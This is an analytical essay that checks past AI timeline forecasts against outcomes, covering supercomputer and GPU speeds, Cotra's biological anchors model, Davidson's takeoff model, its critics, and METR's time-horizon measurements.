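log2(10^14 / 1.5 × 10^12) = 6.1

log2(10^17 / 1.5 × 10^12) = 16.0

He assumed a doubling every 12 or 18 months. That gives 2004 or 2007 for the lower requirement and 2014 or 2022 for the upper one. His published ranges are 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, so three of his four dates are one or two years later than the calculated ones.

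Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed at solving a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The next table compares its lists with the two growth rates.

| FLOP/s | 12-month doubling | 18-month doubling | First machine on the TOP500 above this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2007 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 |
| 10^15 | 2007 | 2012 | Roadrunner, June 2008 |
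| 10^16 | 2010 | 2017 | K computer, November 2011 |
| 10^17 | 2014 | 2022 | Summit, June 2018 |

Every threshold fell between the two dates, which is impressive for a twenty-year extrapolation. The other forecasters' supercomputer dates were also close. Supercomputers met Moravec's requirement three years before his decade ended. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that they would reach 2 × 10^16 around 2010, and they did so in 2013. In 2005 he correctly forecast that they would reach 10^16 early in the next decade.

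But the growth slowed. The top speed doubled about every 13 months until late 2011 and about every 22 months from then until Summit. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of computing power, probably had little predictive force beyond about 2012. His shorter-range update in 2000 was less accurate. He wrote that hardware was running ahead of schedule and that IBM expected a machine of more than 10^15 operations per second around 2005, which was three years too early. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a later version of his argument, assumed a doubling every two years and predicted that hardware would reach the upper estimate of the brain's computing power before 2019, which fits Summit.

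Some of the increase came from larger budgets. Bostrom quoted prices of $85 million to $94 million for the leading machines at the time, but the K computer cost around a billion dollars. He recognised the problem in 2000, when he suggested tracking how much computing an inflation-adjusted $100 million would buy.

The table below lists the forecasts. Where a forecast has two hardware dates, the earlier is for a top supercomputer and the later is for a $1,000 machine.

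| Forecast | Requirement per second | Assumed doubling time | Hardware date | Capability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | None | None | None | 2005 to 2030, superhuman intelligence |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 12 months, perhaps shortening | By 2008; 2020s | About 2048, all human skills |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 12 to 18 months | 2004 to 2024, supercomputer only | By 2033, superintelligence |
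| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 12 months | About 2010; 2020 | 2029, human level |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 12 months, shortening | Early 2010s; 2020 to 2025 | 2029, human level |

Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely.

### What $1,000 bought

Edge's *The Singularity* gives the simplest form of Kurzweil's claim, that $1,000 of computing would equal the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second in about twenty years. Testing this claim requires deciding what counts as a calculation, because a chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. Makers of graphics cards quote a different speed for each number format.

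Graphics cards are the fairest consumer hardware to use, because they do the repetitive arithmetic Kurzweil had in mind. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in 2020 at $699 and the RTX 5080 in 2025 at $999. The table gives their rated top speeds and how far each falls short of Kurzweil's lower requirement of 10^16. Using his 1999 figure instead doubles the shortfalls.

| Number format | RTX 3080 (2020) | Short of 10^16 by | RTX 5080 (2025) | Short of 10^16 by |
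|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.7 × 10^11 | 21,000x | 8.8 × 10^11 | 11,000x |
| 32-bit | 3.0 × 10^13 | 340x | 5.6 × 10^13 | 180x |
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^14 | 84x | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44x |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 9.5 × 10^14 | 11x | 1.8 × 10^15 | 5.6x |

The $1,000 claim failed in every number format, both in 2020 and in 2025. How badly it failed depends on the format, since the 2020 card's speed varies by a factor of 2,000 between formats. Short numbers are arguably appropriate, because Kurzweil was counting signals at synapses and a synapse's strength may need only a few bits. But the card's 4-bit rating is too high for this comparison. It includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and it counts each multiplication and addition separately, whereas Kurzweil counted one calculation per connection. Correcting for both divides the rating by four, leaving the 2020 card about 42 times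 too slow.

Inflation matters much less. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) estimates that $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 twenty years later. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $1,500, which buys two RTX 3080s at list price but leaves almost nothing for the rest of the computer. The two cards' combined 4-bit rating is still five times too low.

The post tests a related claim, that a $4,000 device would match the brain by 2019. It compares the forecast with a version of the Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second, which is about 1,800 times too slow. The forecast was wrong, as the post concludes, but by less than this comparison suggests, because graphics cards offered far more speed for the money.

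Kurzweil's appendix formula did better than his headline date, at least for a while. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it says

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This gives 1.1 × 10^15 for 2020. The RTX 3080's 4-bit rating, scaled up from $699 to $1,000, is 1.4 × 10^15, so the curve was almost exactly right on the most generous count. For 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10^16, nearly 30 times the RTX 5080's best rating. Speed per dollar rose by only about a third between the two cards, whereas Kurzweil expected it to double every year.

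Moravec's forecast required only 10^14 operations per second. If one instruction counts as one 16-bit operation, the $699 RTX 3080 exceeded that in 2020, well within the period he forecast. If it counts as one 32-bit operation, neither card reaches 10^14. He also estimated that the machine would need 100 terabytes of memory, and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a similar amount by 2023. The RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes. Even ordinary computer memory cost two or three dollars a gigabyte in 2023, so 100 terabytes would have cost at least $200,000.

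### From hardware to intelligence

None of these forecasters thought that a fast enough computer would become intelligent by itself. Their argument, put together from Bostrom's version and Moravec's, has four premises:

1. Matching a human mind takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second.
2. The fastest computers will reach those speeds in the first quarter of the 21st century.
3. AI researchers will have similar machines within about ten years of that.
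4. By then, someone will know how to program them.

If all four are true, human-level AI should follow soon after the hardware. The supercomputer lists confirm the premise about speed. Researchers also got their machines roughly when forecast. Nvidia's V100 chip, which does about 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, went on sale in 2017, twelve years after Blue Gene/L passed that speed.

The computing power required is itself uncertain. Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he gave no independent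 evidence for that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate of the brain's computing power.

The programming premise fared worst. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would reveal enough of the brain's learning rules and initial structure by 2012. It didn't, and engineers succeeded instead with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Bostrom had doubts about this method because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons and needed detailed feedback that seemed hard to supply. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. The text provides the feedback, since the network learns by predicting each next token. Bostrom's broader idea, that large networks could learn most of what they needed from experience, has held up much better than his view of where the learning rule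 would come from.

The lag between hardware and capability depends on which milestones one picks. The table uses the three-player Turing test result reported in 2025 as one measure of capability. For AGI, it gives only a minimum lag, because researchers still disagreed in October 2026 about whether any system qualified.

| Hardware milestone | Year | Years until the Turing test result | Years until AGI |
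|---|---|---|---|
| Top supercomputer, 10^14 | 2005 | 20 | At least 21 |
| Top supercomputer, 10^15 | 2008 | 17 | At least 18 |
| Top supercomputer, 10^17 | 2018 | 7 | At least 8 |
| $1,000 of graphics card, 10^14 at 16 bits | 2020 | 5 | At least 6 |

If Moravec's requirement is right, the delay is two decades for supercomputers and five years for computers within his $1,000 budget. Vinge expected some lag because he thought the software would take so much trial and error that hardware would go well past the brain's power before a machine became self-aware.

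### Was running the program ever the obstacle?

The best defence of these forecasts is that hardware did limit AI progress. According to Moravec, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and more groups shared it, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this view the forecasters were right about the main constraint, and a machine that passes for human in 2025 is close enough to dates like 2029 and 2030 to count in their favour.

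Hardware close to what existed in 1997 could have slowly run LLaMa-3.1-405B, which interrogators judged to be human in 56% of games. The model needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at full efficiency the fastest computer of December 1997 could have produced nearly two tokens a second, about the pace of a good typist. A real machine would have run well below its top speed, so its output would have been slower. The model's parameters fill 800 gigabytes, and Moravec noted that the latest supercomputers of the time could have a trillion bytes (1,000 gigabytes) of memory.

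Nobody in 1997 could have made that program, because training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The most serious objection to this approach is that the forecasters estimated when a computer could run a mind, although producing one takes more computation. Moravec came close to recognizing this when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors, then copy the results. Multiplying his figure of 10^14 by 1,000 gives 10^17, which moves the supercomputer date from 2005 to 2018. But he treated training as a reason robots could manage with less computing power, and left it out of his dates.

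The training figure is for one model trained with one method, and a better method might need far less computation. With Meta's method, the 1997 machine would have taken about 800,000 years to train the model, and Summit, running at its TOP500 speed, would have taken about ten years.

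## Training compute and the biological anchors model

The biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast based on the compute needed to train an AI, not just to run it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when people would develop transformative AI (TAI), AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

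The biological anchors model uses the intersection method, but both the requirement and the supply change over time. The requirement is the computation needed to train a transformative model, and it falls as researchers find better algorithms. The supply is the computation available for the largest training run anyone can afford, and it rises as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Forecasters often multiply training computation by the gain from better algorithms and call the product effective compute.

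### The six anchors

Nobody knows how much computation TAI needs, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. Each guess is a distribution that spans several orders of magnitude, and the table shows its median, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
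| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every few seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
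| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. The research group Epoch AI describes it as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She raised this to 10^28 FLOP, partly because she gave less probability to the lowest totals. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had already used about 10^23 FLOP in training and was not transformative.

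The evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal evolution by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. Nearly all of those animals are nematodes, which are tiny worms.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because the networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. She then used this figure to estimate the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and 0.1 to 10 inputs a second should be enough to match human speech and reactions. These ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

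The training computation then follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, the computation it does in what would be one second for a person. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model learns from, where K and α come from experiments on how much data larger networks need. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback.

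At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a training run of 10^31 FLOP gives the model 10^15 subjective seconds, or about 32 million years. If feedback comes every second, that is roughly three pieces of feedback per parameter. Getting the same amount of feedback at one piece per year would take 30 million times as much computation, or about 3 × 10^38 FLOP. Horizon length therefore accounts for almost all of the gap between the short and long anchors, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

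Cotra had arguments for both short and long horizons. A model that answers customer service calls gets most of its feedback quickly, because much of the job is writing sensible English, which is tested at every word. She thought short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, with feedback arriving only after years. The length of a task is a poor guide to its horizon length, since even people learning to run a company get plenty of feedback within days.

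Horizon length is easy to confuse with the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task a finished AI system can complete. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, confuses the two when it concludes that the seconds anchor is ruled out because AI now handles tasks that take people hours. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can do an hour's work is, if anything, evidence that training with short feedback can produce the ability to do long tasks.

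### From computation to dates

For each year, Cotra's model works out how much computation the best-funded project could buy. It then takes each anchor, finds the chance that the anchor's requirement is below that amount, and averages the chances by weight. In symbols,

P(year) = sum over anchors of weight × Pr(requirement in that year ≤ affordable FLOP in that year).

Three trends determine how much compute training requires and how much a developer can buy. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total gain from algorithms by 2100 at 100x for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and up to 100,000x for the evolution anchor. She expected the largest training run to cost about $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, with the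 cost then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

The biological anchors model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. Strictly, these are the chances that someone could afford the computation. Someone would still have to spend the money and train the AI.

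Multiplying the trends together roughly reproduces the median date. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, near the medium-horizon anchor, and the supply starts at GPT-3's 10^23, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude.

| Period | Spending per year | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Combined | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 3.7x | 2.8 |
| 2025 to 2042 | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 2.4x | 6.4 |
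| After 2042 | 1.03x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.8 by the early 2050s |

Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042 and can then grow only as fast as the economy, at an assumed 3% a year. Cotra's date of 2052 therefore depends on spending growth slowing after 2025 and again in about 2042. If the pace of 2020 to 2025 had continued, the supply would have reached 10^35 about ten years earlier.

### Davidson's extension

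Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which her colleague Tom Davidson included in his 2023 model. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over a larger share of tasks, weighted by how much people earn from doing them. A task counts as automated once it would be profitable to hand it to AI and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

The central quantity is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000. Crossing that gap takes ten years if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, and less than four if it grows 12x a year.

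Within the gap, each research task that AI takes over adds to the total research effort. This improves algorithms and chips, which allow the next models to take over more tasks. The model assumes that doubling the effort put into software gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so effort growing at 2.4x a year improves algorithms by 2.4^1.25, or about 3x, a year. Investors speed up progress further once they see how much AI could earn.

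If the total requirement is held fixed, a smaller gap makes full automation arrive later in this model, because weaker AI systems can then automate very little and so give researchers less help along the way. According to Alexander, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### The comparison with data

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements of the actual values. Alexander used the comparison to explain why the anchors model now looks about twenty years too slow. In the table below, the expected growth in physical computation follows from his other two figures.

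| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

(It is a coincidence that 3.6x appears twice.) The time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is

12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years.

Together, the corrections move the forecast from 2042 to 2032. Most of the change comes from algorithmic progress. Counting from 2020, correcting that alone cuts the wait from 22 years to 13. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they ignored that companies were training their models for longer, which added to the error.

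Crox found an even bigger miss. He calculated that Davidson's original model had effective compute growing only 2.5x a year, and he estimated the real figure at about 12x, with computation growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms becoming 3x as efficient. Alexander's 3.6x fits what Cotra expected for 2020 to 2025, before the slowdown in spending growth that she forecast.

Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's numbers. He omits that Crox, in addition to using those numbers, lowered the requirement. Crox's date is for AI that could do all the economic tasks people did in 2020.

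| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With the lower requirement | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |

For the lower requirement, Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. On Davidson's curve, full automation would then require 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence and that anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. He then built three scenarios, dated 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035, and gave 2030 as their average.

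The 2026 scenario has almost certainly failed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that none of the six models it tested, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, did its staff's work to the standard it expects of an employee.

The measured growth rates alone bring Davidson's date forward by about five years. The rest of the move to 2030 depends on a guess about how much research AI could do in 2024. The compute requirement may matter even more in Cotra's model. One critic kept all her other inputs, replaced her distribution of requirements with one he thought reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. Faster growth and a lower requirement lead to the same date, so a corrected model's agreement with today's expectations doesn't show which correction was right.

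### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image classifiers and found that the best one of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative models, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving results on such benchmarks, which nobody can do with a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. A transformative model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

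She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that readers might reasonably move it in either direction. Later research contradicted her estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the compute required for image models was halving every nine months, a gain of 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) put the gain for language models at about 3x a year, using data from 2012 to 2023. Alexander's explanation is that the rate can be ten times higher for hard tasks than for easy ones, such as matching AlexNet by 2019, because researchers have already found the simple improvements for easy tasks.

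At 3x a year, researchers would reach Cotra's hundredfold limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in just over four years. She had expected this to take until 2100.

Even 3x a year may be too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines models from 2023 to 2025. At each level of capability, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. By this measure, the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a basic text predictor into a useful assistant, whereas Ho and colleagues covered only the initial training.

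The next table takes 3x as the rate until 2023 and a range of rates after that. Physical computation grows 3.6x a year throughout.

| Gain from algorithms after 2023 | Growth in effective compute | Supply reaches 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 4.7x | 2036 |
| 3x a year | 11x | 2032 |
| 16x a year | 58x | 2028 |
| 60x a year | 216x | 2027 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high. The MIRI figure is for developers who are catching up, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a shortcut the leader doesn't have. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the estimate was too high for several reasons, but agreed that 3x was too low for catching up.

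Prices offer a rough cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of better algorithms. However, this is the price of using a model, not training one, and it also falls when chips get cheaper.

Treating better algorithms as a simple multiplier may be a mistake. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, beat older designs at large scale but do worse at small scale, so their benefit depends on how much computation they get. Other improvements, such as careful tuning, often help one model but not the next. If gains depend on scale, no single yearly rate is correct, and compounding such a rate over a decade can produce an error of orders of magnitude.

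### The tournament's inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides another check on Cotra's trends. Forecasters in the tournament answered several questions close to the inputs of her model. Rose Hadshar and the institute put those answers into the model and kept Cotra's anchors in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The right-hand column below comes from one version of the spreadsheet.

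| Input | Cotra | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that spending to double | about 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar reports that Cotra's inputs gave a 46% chance that the computation for TAI would be affordable by 2050. Using the tournament's inputs instead moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090, and slow growth in spending contributed most to the delay. The forecasters gave even later dates when asked directly when TAI would arrive, so they presumably doubted that being able to afford the computation would be sufficient to produce it.

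Cotra was much closer on spending. By one estimate, GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train, which is 40% of her figure and more than ten times the tournament's. The median forecaster expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost $100 million, and the most aggressive forecasts were no higher than $250 million, so by that estimate GPT-4.5 exceeded both figures five years early. The forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and before OpenAI had revealed anything about GPT-4, but Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing.

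Spending hasn't slowed since. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Those totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them, so they aren't directly comparable with the cost of one training run.

The tournament did better on algorithms. It forecast that the compute required would halve every 1.6 years, which is a 1.5x improvement a year. That is still half the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, but faster than Cotra's. The question covered only image classification up to 2030, so applying the answer to TAI until 2100 is a large extrapolation.

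### Do the anchors bear on the answer?

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that the computation in brains or in evolution has no known connection to the computation an AI project needs, because the project will use different methods and the amount of computation needed depends on the methods. He expected a change of approach that no smooth curve of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could build in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued for earlier dates. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would keep looking for better ones and would probably find one.

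Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra didn't claim that developers would copy the brain or evolution, and she didn't offer her computation estimates as a complete forecast. Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses people pointed out, but he still gave the method more weight than any other consideration he could assess for himself, because it split a vague question into parts that people could argue about separately.

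In 2026 the two sides disagreed about who had been right. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date, but that the change of approach he expected never came. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Alexander sees one partial exception, test-time compute (letting a model reason at length before it answers), but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

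A reply to Alexander from the same year argues that test-time compute is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it improved AI without a matching increase in training computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* supports this with findings that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, and that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. In response, a commenter pointed out that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs. Training computation has become a less complete measure of progress than it was in 2020, but test-time compute still uses the same networks and still improves with computation, so it is a much smaller change than the aeroplane was.

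The reply's more serious complaint is about averaging. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is roughly right. If five independent guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five, but horizon length alone spans a factor of ten million. The author also thinks that including the evolution anchor, which is mostly a count of nematodes, should have made readers doubt the reasoning behind the other anchors. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That shows the evolution anchor does little harm, but it also means the forecast depends almost entirely on the medium-horizon anchor, whose evidence is an analogy with the brain and a guess about feedback.

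The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, that the complicated model depended mostly on one assumption, that the price of computing would keep falling. If it falls for long enough, any finite requirement becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. He was right that one or two trends decided the result. But prices, which worried him most, turned out close to the forecast, and most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which he had mentioned only in passing.

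Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised how the model handles uncertainty. Cotra used broad distributions for the compute requirement but single values for the price and algorithm trends, which he thought made the output overconfident. His criticism is supported by how much the forecast depends on those trends. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and physical computation growing 2.8x a year, the wait is 23 years if algorithmic progress is 1.2x a year and 13 years if it is 3x. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess, but Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. A distribution over growth rates would have put more probability on those dates.

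### The untested requirement

Forecasts of the trends can be checked within a few years, as Cotra's have been, but nobody has yet observed how much computation TAI takes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If algorithms improve 3x a year from 2020, that run would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP in Cotra's terms, more than the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors require. At her own rate of 1.3x a year, it would be equivalent to only 3 × 10^30 FLOP, enough only for the lifetime anchor.

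The table shows when a supply that grows steadily from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 would reach each anchor. It omits Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6x a year | Reached at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

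At the measured rate, training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but AI had not had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. That is slight evidence against the anchor, which had only 5% of the weight. The next anchors will test the model more strongly because they carry more weight. If training runs pass 3 × 10^34 effective FLOP in the early 2030s and nothing transformative follows, the anchors that held 65% of Cotra's probability will look too low. If TAI arrives well before 10^31, the neural network and genome anchors will look too high.

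Both tests require knowing how much effective compute a model has used, which depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. At 10.7x a year, the largest training runs had reached about 10^29 effective FLOP by 2026, a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor. With the MIRI rates from 2023 onwards, they had reached between 2 × 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP, which is above the anchor.

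## Task length as a measure of progress

The biological anchors model starts from the computation used in training. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, instead measures what finished AI systems can do. It estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

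The model itself may need only minutes for a task, so its time horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended. METR (2026) corrected that misreading in a January note on the measure's limits. A time horizon also differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly software problems, take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples alone how to convert data from one format to another, and to write a program that does it. A program scores every task.

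To find each task's length, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and some who failed might have finished with more time. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

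Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

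A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. The next table uses that value for a model with a 50% horizon of five hours. The last column uses a simpler rule that the philosopher Toby Ord explored in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The rule assumes a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time, so the chance of success halves with every extra five hours.

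| Task length | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 50 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

Two models of failure with the same 50% horizon can therefore predict success rates that differ by a factor of a hundred on tasks ten times longer. This supports the suggestion in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, that the whole curve of success rate against task length is a more complete summary than its midpoint.

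METR calculates confidence intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples of its tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The intervals are wide, but the errors are correlated across models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the growth rate more than any single measurement. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the tasks are unlike real work.

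### The measurements

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and at 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
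|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

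The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit and which tasks go into the test.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

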